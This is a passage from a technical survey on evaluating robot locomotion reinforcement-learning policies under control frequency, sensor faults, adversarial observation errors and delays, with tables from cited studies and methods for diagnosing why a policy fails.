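| 50 Hz | 20 ms | 50 ms | 2.5 |
| 100 Hz | 10 ms | 30 ms | 3 |
| 200 Hz | 5 ms | 20 ms | 4 |

The slowest policies tolerate more than four times as much delay in milliseconds as the fastest one, but the order reverses when delay is measured in control steps. A paper that reported only steps would make the 200 Hz policy look the most robust, although it would fail first on the same robot.

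Gangapurwala and colleagues attribute the tolerance of slow policies to the joints having time to settle between commands. As on the Minitaur, a motor controller that runs faster than the policy moves the joints towards the policy's targets. In a simulation of a single joint, they changed the targets 5 or 200 times a second and tried four stiffness settings for the motor controller. At 5 Hz, the joint reached nearly the same position before each new target, whatever the stiffness. At 200 Hz, it was still moving when the next target arrived, so the policy's readings depended on how the motor responded. This explanation assumes that the motor controller settles reliably, because a joint that kept swinging past its target would cause trouble at 5 Hz too.

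They suggest that a slow policy works more like a planner, choosing the next posture and leaving the details to the motor controller. To check this, they calculated how strongly the commands of a 10 Hz and a 200 Hz policy responded to each input. The 200 Hz policy depended on many more inputs, and on joint velocities more than joint positions. The 10 Hz policy used joint velocities little and the body's velocity hardly at all. The pendulum with kd = 40 also responded strongly to velocity, and it had a short delay margin, but a dependence on velocity doesn't by itself prove that a policy has high gains.

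Policies that run at low frequencies may also have been trained more on outdated information. At 5 Hz, the command being carried out is on average 100 ms old, so a policy trained at that frequency can't rely on instant corrections.

Running a policy at a low frequency can make it less capable. On the real ANYmal, the 5 Hz policy could walk only slowly and failed to recover from unstable positions, and in simulation the 8 Hz policy did worse on rough ground than the 10 Hz one. The 200 Hz policy made the real joints vibrate, while policies at 25 Hz and below did not. The slower policies also took longer steps, and the training rewards needed slight adjustments for each frequency, so frequency may not explain all of these differences. The delay a policy can tolerate also depends on more than its frequency. ANYmal's 50 Hz policy still worked with 50 ms of delay, but 20 ms was enough to disrupt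 the Go2's bounding at the same frequency.

### Faults in a single sensor

A comparison with a controller that ignores its sensors shows how much of a score depends on feedback in the first place. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave each joint a target that follows a sine wave:

target = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

The amplitude a, timing φ and offset b are constants. The phase θ advances at one speed while the leg swings and at another while it supports the body. A search program tried many sets of constants and kept those with high returns. A standard motor controller still uses joint readings to turn targets into torques, but Raffin and colleagues count it as part of the robot, so the baseline is immune to sensor faults by design.

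They compared it with four learning algorithms on five Gymnasium tasks, with ten seeds each and a million training steps. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) train neural networks. Augmented Random Search (ARS) adjusts a much simpler linear policy by trial and error. The table gives the average clean returns.

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Sine waves |
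|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 |
| Walker | 3,192 | – | 563 | 444 | 1,508 |

The table omits the published PPO result for the walker because it is identical to the hopper's, including the error margin, and is probably a misprint. SAC clearly outperforms the sine waves in every environment except the swimmer, but a fixed sine-wave rhythm still achieves almost half of SAC's return on the walker.

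Raffin and colleagues then tested the trained policies with a fault in one sensor, the first in their list of readings. They either added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5 to its reading or held the reading at zero or five. In a separate test, they left the sensors alone and pushed the robot in random directions with a force of 5 newtons about 50 times per episode.

SAC's advantage disappeared quickly under noise and sensor failure. PPO and ARS were the most robust of the learned policies, but they also lost some of their score. The sine waves lost score only in the test with pushes, because they could not react to them. Raffin and colleagues plotted only combined scores for the five tasks, so the loss on each task is unclear.

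These faults affect only one reading, but they are large. In the Gymnasium walker, the first reading is the height of the torso, which starts at about 1.25 m. Noise of 0.5 could make a standing walker appear to be below the 0.8 m limit, and a reading of 5 would place its torso five metres above the ground. No such value occurs in training, so it is unsurprising that policies perform poorly. A SAC policy trained with noise of 0.2 on this sensor performed much better, apparently because it had learned to ignore the reading.

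Raffin and colleagues also tested SAC and the sine waves on a cat-sized robot with eight joints and springs in its legs, again without randomizing the simulator. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 m/s in simulation to 0.04 m/s on the robot, while the sine waves' speed fell from 0.55 m/s to 0.36 m/s. SAC's commands changed too rapidly for the real motors, whose dynamics the simulation left out. Sensor noise may also have contributed, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

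### Random noise and the worst case

Most tests use random noise, but a policy that performs well under it may still fail when errors of the same size follow a more harmful pattern. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this problem with an imagined adversary that may change each reading by up to a limit ε at every step and tries to make the return as low as possible. The policy is fixed, and the adversary changes only the readings the policy receives, not the true state of the body. In the locomotion tasks, ε applies to the rescaled readings, so 0.05 means 5% of a reading's normal standard deviation.

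A PPO policy for the simulated humanoid scored 5,271 without errors and 5,648 with random errors of up to 0.075. The increase is small compared with the standard deviation across clean episodes (1,074), so it doesn't mean that noise helped. The policy scored 884 with the most damaging errors that Zhang and colleagues found within the same limit.

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) found even larger gaps with stronger attacks. They trained 17 PPO policies per task and reported the median policy's performance, averaged over 50 episodes.

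| Task | Limit on each error | Clean return | Random errors | Worst errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.15 | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 |

Random errors reduced the Ant policy's return by 1% and the walker policy's by less than 1%. Errors within the same limits but with a harmful pattern reduced the walker policy's return to 7% of its original value and made the Ant policy's return negative.

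A simple calculation explains much of the gap. Suppose a command depends equally on n readings and changes by w when one of them changes by 1. If every reading is off by ε in the harmful direction, the command changes by n · w · ε. If the errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is w · ε · √(n/3). The worst case is therefore √(3n) times as large as the typical one, which is about 7 times for the walker's 17 readings and about 18 times for a body with 105 readings. Independent errors also partly cancel over time. Over ten steps, random changes typically add up to about 3.2 times the change in one step, while changes that always push the same way add up to 10 times.

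Running more random episodes won't reveal the worst case. The chance that 17 independent errors all land in the most harmful tenth of their range is 1 in 10¹⁷ at any one step, and a fall may require a harmful pattern over many steps. If a policy completes 50 random episodes without a fall, its true fall rate under that kind of noise is probably below about 6%. This estimate is useful for random noise, but it can't be used to set an upper limit on the damage from other errors of the same size.

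The tester has to search for harmful patterns of errors, and a weak search method makes the policy look safer than it is. One attack by Zhang and colleagues picks the errors that change the policy's command the most. Under this attack, the walker tested by Li and colleagues scored 4,507, only 3% below its score without the attack. Another attack, which trains a second network to choose the harmful direction, reduced the score to 336. The largest change in a command isn't necessarily the most damaging. An undiscovered pattern could also reduce the score further, since 336 is just the lowest anyone has found for this policy.

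Because the policy is fixed, reinforcement learning can search for the errors that reduce its reward the most. The policy and the simulator together form a new task, where each action is a choice of errors and the reward is the policy's reward with its sign reversed. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, proved that an optimal adversary exists for a fixed policy, and trained an adversary that lowered the policy's reward much more than earlier attacks did. A trained network only approximates the optimal adversary, so the reward measured under its attack isn't guaranteed to be the lowest possible.

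Errors in the commands show the same gap between random noise and deliberate attacks. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a PPO policy for the Ant scored 2,964 without disturbance, 2,429 with random action noise and −114 under the strongest attack. *Keep on Going* (2025) reports that learned attack policies exposed weaknesses in humanoid motion policies that had been trained in randomly varied simulators.

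Missing sensors are easier to test, because the tester can try removing each one. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *Admissable*, removed one reading for a whole episode and recorded the return for the most damaging choice. Their policies had trained with a random reading missing in each episode and received a list showing which one it was. On the Ant, which has 105 readings, these policies still did extremely badly when one particular reading was missing. An average over all the readings can hide such a failure. For example, if a policy scores 5,000 with any of 104 readings missing and zero with the last one missing, its average is 4,952, a loss of only 1%. Testing each missing reading on the Ant takes 105 settings, but testing every pair takes 5,460.

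A worst-case score is usually too pessimistic as a forecast, because real sensor errors aren't chosen to make a robot fall. But errors from bias and delay don't cancel out as random noise does, and they can exceed the limits in these experiments. For a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.3 radian, a limit of 0.05 standard deviations allows an error of only 0.015 radian. A 20 ms delay causes an error of 0.08 radian when the joint moves at 4 rad/s. A policy that withstood every attack within that limit could therefore still fail with a delay of one control step.

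## Retraining under the same fault for comparison

Testing a fixed policy can show that it falls with 40 ms of delay, but showing that another policy would have stayed up requires retraining with the same delay. That takes a full training run, and preferably several with different seeds, whereas the fixed-policy test takes only a few hundred episodes.

### What a fair comparison needs

Success in a retrained comparison proves more than failure does. One policy that walks with the delay shows that the task is possible, but the task could still be possible even if ten policies fall.

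The old policy can score higher under the fault than the retrained one, so the retrained score is not an upper limit for the old policy. A policy trained without delay has already learned to walk, and its gait may still work under a short delay. A new policy that trains with the delay from the start, and has no way to compensate for it, may never learn to walk.

The tester should therefore give the new policy whatever inputs help with delay, above all an action history. But then the two policies differ in both their inputs and their training. A third policy, trained without delay but with the same extra inputs, shows the effect of the inputs alone. Extra inputs can lower performance. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, adding the last 12 commands lowered the score without delay from 97.7% of the reference value to 62.6%.

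It's also worth running the new policy without the delay, because it may be as specialised as the old one, just for a different delay. A policy trained only with a five-step delay learns to act on where the body will be five steps after the latest reading. If the readings then arrive without delay, its commands suit a position the body hasn't reached yet.

Scores from retrained policies are easy to misread as results of fixed-policy tests. Wang and colleagues report that SAC with one step of delay reached 40.3% of its usual score, but each of these policies had trained with the delay for two million steps. The figure therefore describes how well SAC learns with late readings, not the loss when delay is added to a finished policy. A policy trained without delay could do better or worse when tested with it.

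### Many faults at once

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues obtained their delay curves with two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid walk. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, with five seeds per setting. The score is the average return over the last 100 training episodes.

They first varied delay, noise and sensor failures one at a time. Stuck readings, dropped readings and longer delays all lowered the final return. The algorithms tolerated late rewards better. In most tasks, the return dropped sharply only when the reward was delayed by about 100 steps. A finished policy doesn't use the reward, so a late reward can lower a retrained score but never a fixed-policy score.

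When the researchers added inputs that contained only random numbers, the policies for the cart, the walker and the quadruped still reached their normal returns, though the walker learned a little more slowly. The policies had learned during training to ignore the useless inputs.

Then they combined the faults at three levels of difficulty. The table gives D4PG's average returns, out of a maximum of 1,000.

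| Task | No faults | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Quadruped | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

Even at the easy level, the walker's return fell by almost half and the humanoid's by nearly 90%. This level combines noise, sensor failures and three-step delays to both readings and commands with a reward delay of 10 steps, 10 random inputs and a body that changes between episodes. These scores therefore can't show how much of the loss came from delay and noise.

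Some of the other changes are substantial. The humanoid's joint damping varies between 0.6 and 0.8 at the easy level, compared with the default of 0.1 listed by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues. The walker's thigh, by contrast, is at most 11% longer than normal. Part of the humanoid's larger loss may come from its much stiffer movement.

The delay is also substantial, since three steps each for observations and actions add up to six, or 150 ms for the walker and the humanoid at their default step lengths. For a humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m up, the growth rate multiplied by this delay is about 0.5, above Åström's rule of thumb of 0.33. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose easy values that had each allowed nearly normal performance when tested alone, but the two delays add together when both are present.

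The choice of algorithm mattered too. On the humanoid, DMPO scored 788 without faults but only 1 at the easy level, where D4PG scored 103. Neither algorithm had a special mechanism for handling delay. A tester could find out which fault mattered most by retraining without one of the nine faults at a time. With five seeds, that would take 45 more runs for each task and algorithm.

### One step of delay

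Wang and colleagues tested delay alone on Gymnasium's Ant, half-cheetah, hopper and walker, with eight runs per setting. They report scores as a percentage of SAC's return without delay, averaged over the four tasks. The standard algorithms received only the state from some steps earlier.

One step of delay cut SAC's score from 100% to 40.3% and that of TD3, a related algorithm, from 96.3% to 22.9%. With four steps, SAC's score fell to 5.3%, and Wang and colleagues describe the results beyond four steps as catastrophic failure.

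The way SAC learns explains part of this. It trains two networks, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward will follow after the body receives a given command in a given state, and the actor learns to prefer commands the critic rates highly. In the standard set-up with delay, both networks receive the old state, so the critic has to rate a command without information about the state in which it takes effect.

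But the critic is used only during training, when the simulator has already logged every state. Wang and colleagues therefore realigned the log and trained the critic on the undelayed states, while the actor still received the delayed ones. Because only the actor runs after training, the finished policy needs only information that a robot can supply. Their second remedy was to give the actor the commands issued since its latest reading. The next table shows the effect of each remedy.

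| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAC | 100% | 40% | 21% | 5% | −1% | −1% |
| Action history for both networks | 106% | 75% | 64% | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| Undelayed critic | 99% | 93% | 85% | 74% | 47% | 32% |
| Undelayed critic and action history | 101% | 93% | 93% | 78% | 85% | 65% |

At a delay of one step, the undelayed critic alone recovers almost the whole loss. At 12 steps, each remedy recovers about 30 percentage points, and the two together recover 65. The standard errors in the last row are 7 to 11 points, so the rise from four steps to eight is probably due to chance. With both remedies, the policies kept 78% of the normal score at a delay that had reduced standard SAC to 5%. The tasks were therefore still largely possible at that delay, and most of SAC's loss came from how it learned.

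The averages hide large differences between the tasks. With a 12-step delay, the half-cheetah lost about 60% even with both remedies, while the hopper lost about 10%. A step lasts 50 ms for the half-cheetah and only 8 ms for the hopper, so the half-cheetah's delay was 600 ms and the hopper's 96 ms. This probably explains why the hopper lost less, even though it balances on one leg and the half-cheetah can hardly fall over.

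### Why recent commands help

Suppose a cart's speed changes at each step by the value of the command, and the latest reading, taken two steps ago, was 1. The cart now moves at 2 if the last two commands were both +0.5, but it has stopped if they were both −0.5. A policy that receives only the reading has to issue the same command in both cases, although one cart may need to brake and the other to accelerate. If the policy also receives the last two commands, it can work out the current speed.

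This missing information also breaks the Markov property that the learning algorithm relies on. With a one-step delay, the policy receives s(t − 1) and issues a(t). Its next reading, s(t), depends on s(t − 1) and the earlier command a(t − 1), which isn't part of the input.

The policy itself chose that earlier command. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probabilities therefore shift whenever training changes the policy. The environment's rules seem to change as the algorithm learns them, even if the physics stays the same.

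With an action history, the input for a delay of k steps becomes

x(t) = (s(t − k), a(t − k), …, a(t − 1))

One step later, the input is

x(t + 1) = (s(t − k + 1), a(t − k + 1), …, a(t))

The new reading s(t − k + 1) depends only on s(t − k) and a(t − k), which are both in x(t). The remaining commands move up one place, and the last entry is the command the policy just issued. The next input therefore depends only on the current input and command, so the Markov property holds again.

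In theory, the history should contain one past command for each step of delay. Wang and colleagues tested this with a four-step delay and an undelayed critic. The policies scored 47.6% with no past commands, 77.7% with one, 84.3% with two, 80.3% with four and 55.0% with twelve. The results varied by 8 to 20 points, which is too much to tell whether one, two or four commands work best. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from the first one or two commands, and a history much longer than the delay seems to lower the score.

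A long history also makes the input large. The Gymnasium walker has 17 readings and six torques, so a 12-step delay brings the input to 17 + 12 × 6 = 89 numbers, and the policy needs more training to learn how to use them. Recurrent networks did worse in these experiments, though they might have been expected to avoid this problem because they can store past commands themselves. With an undelayed critic and a four-step delay, they scored 37.5%, less than half the score of the ordinary network with a list of commands.

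### Predicting the present state

In most simulators, delay removes little information if the policy has the old state and all later commands. MuJoCo's physics, for example, is deterministic, so the same state and command always produce the same next state. A perfect model could start from the old state, apply the later commands in order, and compute the present state exactly.

A tester can demonstrate this with an old policy, without retraining it. A second copy of the simulator starts from each delayed state, runs the pending commands and passes the result to the policy. If the copy receives the complete state, the policy gets the same input as it would without delay. The only loss comes from the first few steps of the episode, before the policy's own commands reach the body.

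Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, point out that delay should in theory have no effect on deterministic tasks, so they added 5% noise to the commands in their experiments. Anokin and colleagues express the same idea as a lower limit on the loss. If p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation, then in the worst kind of environment a delay of k steps causes a loss at least proportional to 1 − p^k. With p = 0.99, this term is 0.05 for five steps and 0.18 for twenty. In a deterministic environment p is 1, so the limit is zero for any delay.

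Trained policies don't reach this ideal. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes results for BPQL (belief projection-based Q-learning) under constant delays. In BPQL, the actor receives an action history but the critic rates ordinary states, much as in the combined remedy of Wang and colleagues. The table compares BPQL with SAC without delay.

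| Task | Control step | No delay | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 50 ms | 8,608 | 5,213 | 4,282 | 3,063 |
| Humanoid | 15 ms | 3,228 | 3,195 | 2,892 | 1,198 |
| Walker | 8 ms | 3,306 | 2,577 | 2,332 | 847 |
| Inverted pendulum | 40 ms | 964 | 956 | 935 | 609 |

With a 20-step delay, the half-cheetah and the humanoid keep little more than a third of their returns, and the walker keeps about a quarter. An ideal predictor would lose almost nothing after the start, so most of this loss probably comes from the difficulty of learning. The start matters more for the pendulum. BPQL issues random or empty commands until it can use its first reading, which takes 0.8 seconds at this delay.

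Some algorithms learn a model of the body and use it to predict the present state. They usually predict one step at a time, feeding each prediction back into the model until they reach the present, so a small error in the first prediction can grow with each step. Lee and colleagues tested one such algorithm, delayed-SAC, with random delays of up to five steps. It did as well as SAC without delay on the inverted pendulum, whose state has four numbers, but scored only 419 on the humanoid, whose state has 376.

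A policy can also fail because its network is too simple to make the prediction. Anokin and colleagues studied networks whose layers each take one simulator step and work in parallel on readings of different ages. Shortcuts let the newest reading affect the command after a single layer, while older readings pass through more layers. On the half-cheetah, such a network reached a return of 7,892, compared with 11,739 for ordinary SAC without delay.

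To find out why the parallel network scored lower with delay, Anokin and colleagues trained it to imitate a policy that scored 11,000 without delay. The copy scored 7,590, about the same as the network trained by reinforcement learning. Because imitating a good policy didn't help, they concluded that the limit was the network's structure, not the learning algorithm. When they halved the time between readings, the network reached 87% of the undelayed score instead of 67%. Imitation can also help in other retrained comparisons to distinguish a policy that failed to learn from one that couldn't have represented the answer.

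### How noise makes delay costly

Delay becomes a harder problem when something unpredictable happens to the body while the readings are on their way. The simplest example is a single number x, such as the tilt of a pendulum, that follows the rule

x(t + 1) = λ · x(t) + a(t) + w(t)

Here a(t) is the effect of the command and w(t) is a random push with standard deviation σ. The number λ describes what x does by itself: it shrinks if λ is below 1 and grows if λ is above 1. With a delay of two steps, the latest reading is x(t − 2), and applying the rule twice gives

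x(t) = λ² · x(t − 2) + λ · a(t − 2) + a(t − 1) + λ · w(t − 2) + w(t − 1)

The policy can calculate the first three terms from its reading and its action history. The two pushes remain unknown, and no controller can correct for them yet. The older push has already grown by a factor of λ. For a delay of k steps, the variance of the prediction error is

σ² · (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2(k − 1)))

As a one-metre pendulum tips over, its tilt grows exponentially at a rate of 3.13 per second, so with 20 ms steps λ is exp(3.13 × 0.02) = 1.065. The table shows the standard deviation of the error as a multiple of the one-step error. For comparison, it includes a body that settles by itself (λ = 0.9) and one that stays wherever a push leaves it (λ = 1).

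| Delay | Settles | Stays | Tips over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (20 ms) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 steps (40 ms) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 steps (100 ms) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 steps (200 ms) | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 20 steps (400 ms) | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.2 |

For the body that settles, the effects of old pushes fade, so the error soon stops growing. For the pendulum, the effect of each push keeps growing until the policy can respond. If a typical push moves the tilt by 0.005 radian, the error is 0.7° after five steps and 2.6° after twenty.

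The prediction error is zero unless there are both pushes and a delay. With no delay, an exact reading already includes the effect of the pushes. If the policy uses only the latest reading, noise in that reading also grows by a factor of λ^k, which is 1.4 after five steps and 3.5 after twenty. Leong and Doyle derived the same exponential factor for stick balancing.

Wang and colleagues tested several combinations of delay and randomness. In one set of runs, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to commands that range from −1 to 1. In another, the simulator repeated the previous command 30% of the time instead of executing the new one. The action history then includes some commands that the body never carried out, as it does when commands are lost. The table gives the scores of policies with both remedies.

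| Delay in steps | No randomness | Noisy commands | Repeated commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101% | 78% | 69% |
| 4 | 78% | 65% | 58% |
| 8 | 85% | 49% | 39% |
| 12 | 65% | 34% | 32% |

With a delay of four steps, the policies with randomness did not lose a larger share of their score than those without it. With a delay of eight steps, the policies without randomness kept 84% of their undelayed score, while those with noisy commands kept 63% and those with repeated commands 57%. This fits the calculation, in which noise matters more as the delay grows. However, the runs with randomness lasted one million steps and the others two million, which weakens the evidence because policies with long delays may have needed more practice.

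Algorithms that predicted the state explicitly did much worse with noise. With a one-step delay, one such algorithm scored 101.5% without noise and 9.9% with noisy commands. With a four-step delay, its score with noisy commands was higher, at 24.7%. Unavoidable prediction error is smallest at one step, so it can't explain this pattern. The predictor's training probably went wrong.

Too much noise can hide the effect of delay. In a third set of runs, Wang and colleagues added random changes directly to the body's state. Without delay, their policies scored only 32.8% of the normal level with the smallest changes and 11.3% with the largest, so there was little score left for delay to reduce. Adding a 12-step delay left the policies with 80% and 98% of those scores, respectively. A tester who wants to see how noise and delay interact should choose noise that leaves most of the score intact when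 there is no delay.

### Random delays

Delays that vary pose a further problem, because the policy may not receive the information it needs to match a reading with the right commands. Lee and colleagues solve this by making the policy wait for the longest possible delay before it uses any reading. If that delay is 20 steps, the policy uses every reading exactly 20 steps after its measurement, even if it arrived after two. This makes the random delay constant, so any algorithm for constant delays can handle it.

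Holding each reading until the maximum delay has passed worked about as well as the theory predicts. With BPQL as the learning algorithm, the humanoid scored 2,821 under delays of up to 10 steps and 2,892 under a constant delay of 10. However, the policy acts on older readings than necessary. If all delays from 1 to 20 steps are equally likely, a reading arrives after 10.5 steps on average and then waits another 9.5.

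In these experiments, ordinary SAC scored 45 on the walker with delays of up to five steps, compared with 3,306 without delay. SAC sent an empty command whenever it had no new reading, so the motors often received nothing. That rule may account for some of the drop.

Wikman and colleagues avoid waiting by sending several possible commands at once. Their algorithm, ACDA (actor-critic with delay adaptation), sends a table of these commands to a small program on the robot. If the table arrives after three steps, the program uses the third row, which contains commands chosen for that delay. It executes the row's commands in order until a newer table arrives. To predict the state in which a command will take effect, ACDA assumes that the tables already on their way will take equally long. This works best if delays change slowly.

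They tested it with delays recorded on a university library's WiFi network and 5% noise on the commands. BPQL and VDPO, another algorithm for constant delays, waited for the longest delay.

| Algorithm | Half-cheetah | Humanoid | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3,325 | 955 | 514 |
| BPQL | 3,209 | 939 | 995 |
| VDPO | 4,159 | 1,008 | 2,696 |
| ACDA | 8,369 | 5,606 | 4,425 |

ACDA's lead depends partly on the delay the other algorithms assume. With simulated queueing delays, BPQL scored 5,435 on the humanoid, close to ACDA's 5,806. When Wikman and colleagues also tried shorter assumed delays for the constant-delay algorithms, ACDA came first in 15 of 25 benchmarks. Each score is the best of many evaluations during training, which favours algorithms whose performance fluctuates. ACDA's success shows that a retrained policy can do the task when a program on the robot can store and choose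 commands, but a policy that sends one command at a time might still fail.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Delay Distributions*, take a third approach with D2AC, an algorithm that requires the probability of each delay. Its critic rates a command by averaging over the later steps at which the result might arrive, weighted by their probabilities. The critic also estimates a range of possible returns instead of a single average. The policy receives only the latest reading, without an action history.

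On the walker, with delays drawn from two overlapping bell curves, SAC scored 191. Averaging over the possible delays raised this to 3,052, and estimating a range of returns raised it to 4,681. The policy received the same input in all three cases, so the improvement came entirely from training the critic differently. This agrees with the large gain that Wang and colleagues obtained from an undelayed critic alone.

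Yu and colleagues also show that results depend heavily on the delay an algorithm assumes. When they gave BPQL only the average delay, it scored 4,250 on the walker with a constant delay of five steps but 361 with uniformly distributed delays. When Lee and colleagues made BPQL wait for the longest delay, it did no worse on the walker with random delays of up to five steps than with a constant delay of five. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different versions of the task. However, an action history that doesn't match the true delay gives the policy wrong information about which commands have already taken effect.

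No single algorithm is reliable enough to decide whether a task is possible. With a constant delay of five steps, D2AC scored 3,002 on the Ant and BPQL scored 5,458. The humanoid results differ even more. Wang and colleagues report that policies with their two remedies scored 84% without delay and 90% with a 12-step delay, so delay seemed to do no harm. Yu and colleagues got a return of only 708 from the same design with a constant five-step delay, while BPQL reached 5,181. With random delays of up to five steps, Lee and colleagues got 493 from it and 3,158 from BPQL. A tester who retrained with only that design could have concluded that the humanoid can't walk with a five-step delay (75 ms). It's therefore worth trying at least two algorithms designed for delay before concluding that a task is impossible.

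## Finding what the policy depended on

When a finished policy falls with 40 ms of delay but a retrained one walks, their returns don't show why the finished policy failed. Finding the cause takes further experiments, most of which require only that policy and the simulator.

### Six explanations for the same collapse

If the wrapper has passed its checks, there are six main explanations for a collapse. The body may tip over too fast for any controller to cope with the delay. The policy may have lacked information, such as the commands still waiting to take effect. Its gains may have been too high, like those of the pendulum controller that failed at 33 ms. It may have relied on exact contact timing, or on a quantity that no sensor on the robot measures, such as the body's speed over the ground. Or the fault may have produced inputs that never occurred in training, such as a torso height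 of zero, and training doesn't determine how a network responds to those.

The table gives a test result that separates each pair.

| Explanation A | Explanation B | Result that points to A | Result that points to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Any of the other five | A calculation rules out every controller | Another controller copes with the fault |
| Missing information | High gains | A retrained policy copes only with added memory | A retrained policy with the same inputs but smoother commands copes |
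| Missing information | Contact timing | A short delay causes falls at any point in the stride | A short delay causes falls only around a landing |
| Missing information | Unmeasurable quantity | The policy still falls when that quantity alone is exact again | The policy stays up when that quantity alone is exact again |
| Missing information | Unfamiliar inputs | A retrained policy copes only with added memory | A retrained policy copes with the same inputs |
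| High gains | Contact timing | The robot shakes even when it stands still | The robot stands steadily but stumbles when it lands |
| High gains | Unmeasurable quantity | Small errors in many channels cause shaking | Only errors in one channel cause falls |
| High gains | Unfamiliar inputs | Shaking starts while all readings are in their normal range | Trouble starts only when a reading leaves its normal range |
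| Contact timing | Unmeasurable quantity | Small bumps cause falls even with exact readings | The policy handles small bumps if its readings are exact |
| Contact timing | Unfamiliar inputs | The readings before the fall are normal but late | The readings before the fall never occurred in training |
| Unmeasurable quantity | Unfamiliar inputs | A policy retrained without the reading walks badly | A policy retrained without the reading walks well |

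Several explanations can be true at once. For example, a policy with high gains may also depend on exact timing, in which case fixing one problem restores only part of the score.

### One sensor at a time

To find which readings matter, the tester can disturb one channel and leave the others exact. It also helps to disturb every channel and then restore one at a time. The two tests can give different results when channels carry overlapping information. For example, a policy that receives both joint velocity and a history of joint positions may still work when either one is disturbed but fail when both are.

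Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, measured each reading's influence without removing any. Their policies for a simulated quadruped received nine kinds of reading, made up of 64 numbers. At each step, the researchers used the network's gradients to calculate how much each number contributed to the commands. Joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the influence. Policies trained with only these four kinds of reading performed about as well as policies trained with all nine.

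The body's linear velocity is the questionable reading in this list because a simulator provides it exactly, while a legged robot usually has to estimate it. During trotting and bounding, it alternated with joint positions as the most influential reading within each stride.

A policy can rely heavily on a reading that the task doesn't require. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) gives the policy its last three commands instead of linear velocity. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a real humanoid that withstands pushes even though its walking policy receives only joint-encoder measurements.

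To find out whether the task requires a reading or the policy just learned to use it, the tester can train a new policy without that reading. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) does this for a quadruped controller's outputs, training five extra policies from scratch, each with one group of outputs fixed at a neutral value so that the other outputs could adapt. The neutral value for the upward force on each standing leg was 125 newtons, because with zero force the legs would not have held up the body. For a sensor, a similar choice is the average reading from normal walking.

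The ranking of readings by importance can depend on the method. In *Acrobotics* (2025), a paper on quadruped parkour, removing any one kind of reading about the robot's own body changed performance, but angular velocity and foot contact seemed to matter less than the rest. Yu and colleagues ranked angular velocity among the four most important kinds. The tasks differed, and a reading can influence many commands even if a retrained policy could get most of the same information from other sources.

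Varying how many time steps of sensor readings a policy receives tests whether it needs information that a single step leaves out. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) compares policies that received one, two, three, five or seven steps of readings, on a quadruped whose joints could lose power. Performance improved significantly from one step to two and hardly at all after that. A single step evidently left out useful information, perhaps about how the body was changing, and one earlier step supplied most of it.

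### How strongly the commands respond

To measure a policy's gains, the tester records states from a clean run, changes one reading slightly in each and divides the change in the command by the change in the reading. Suppose a command between −1 and 1 changes by 5 when a reading changes by one standard deviation. Noise of 0.1 standard deviations, drawn independently at each step, then makes the command jump by typically 5 · 0.1 · √2 ≈ 0.7 from one step to the next, about a third of its range.

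In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) disturbed all the readings at once. At each state, they drew ten sets of random errors and recorded half the mean squared change in the commands. For one hopper policy, this was 1.04, 4.16 and 16.47 (in units of 0.0001) at noise scales of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. Each doubling of the noise roughly quadrupled the squared change, so the change in the commands was roughly proportional to the noise. A sudden jump in this sequence would suggest that the larger errors had produced inputs unlike those the network was trained on.

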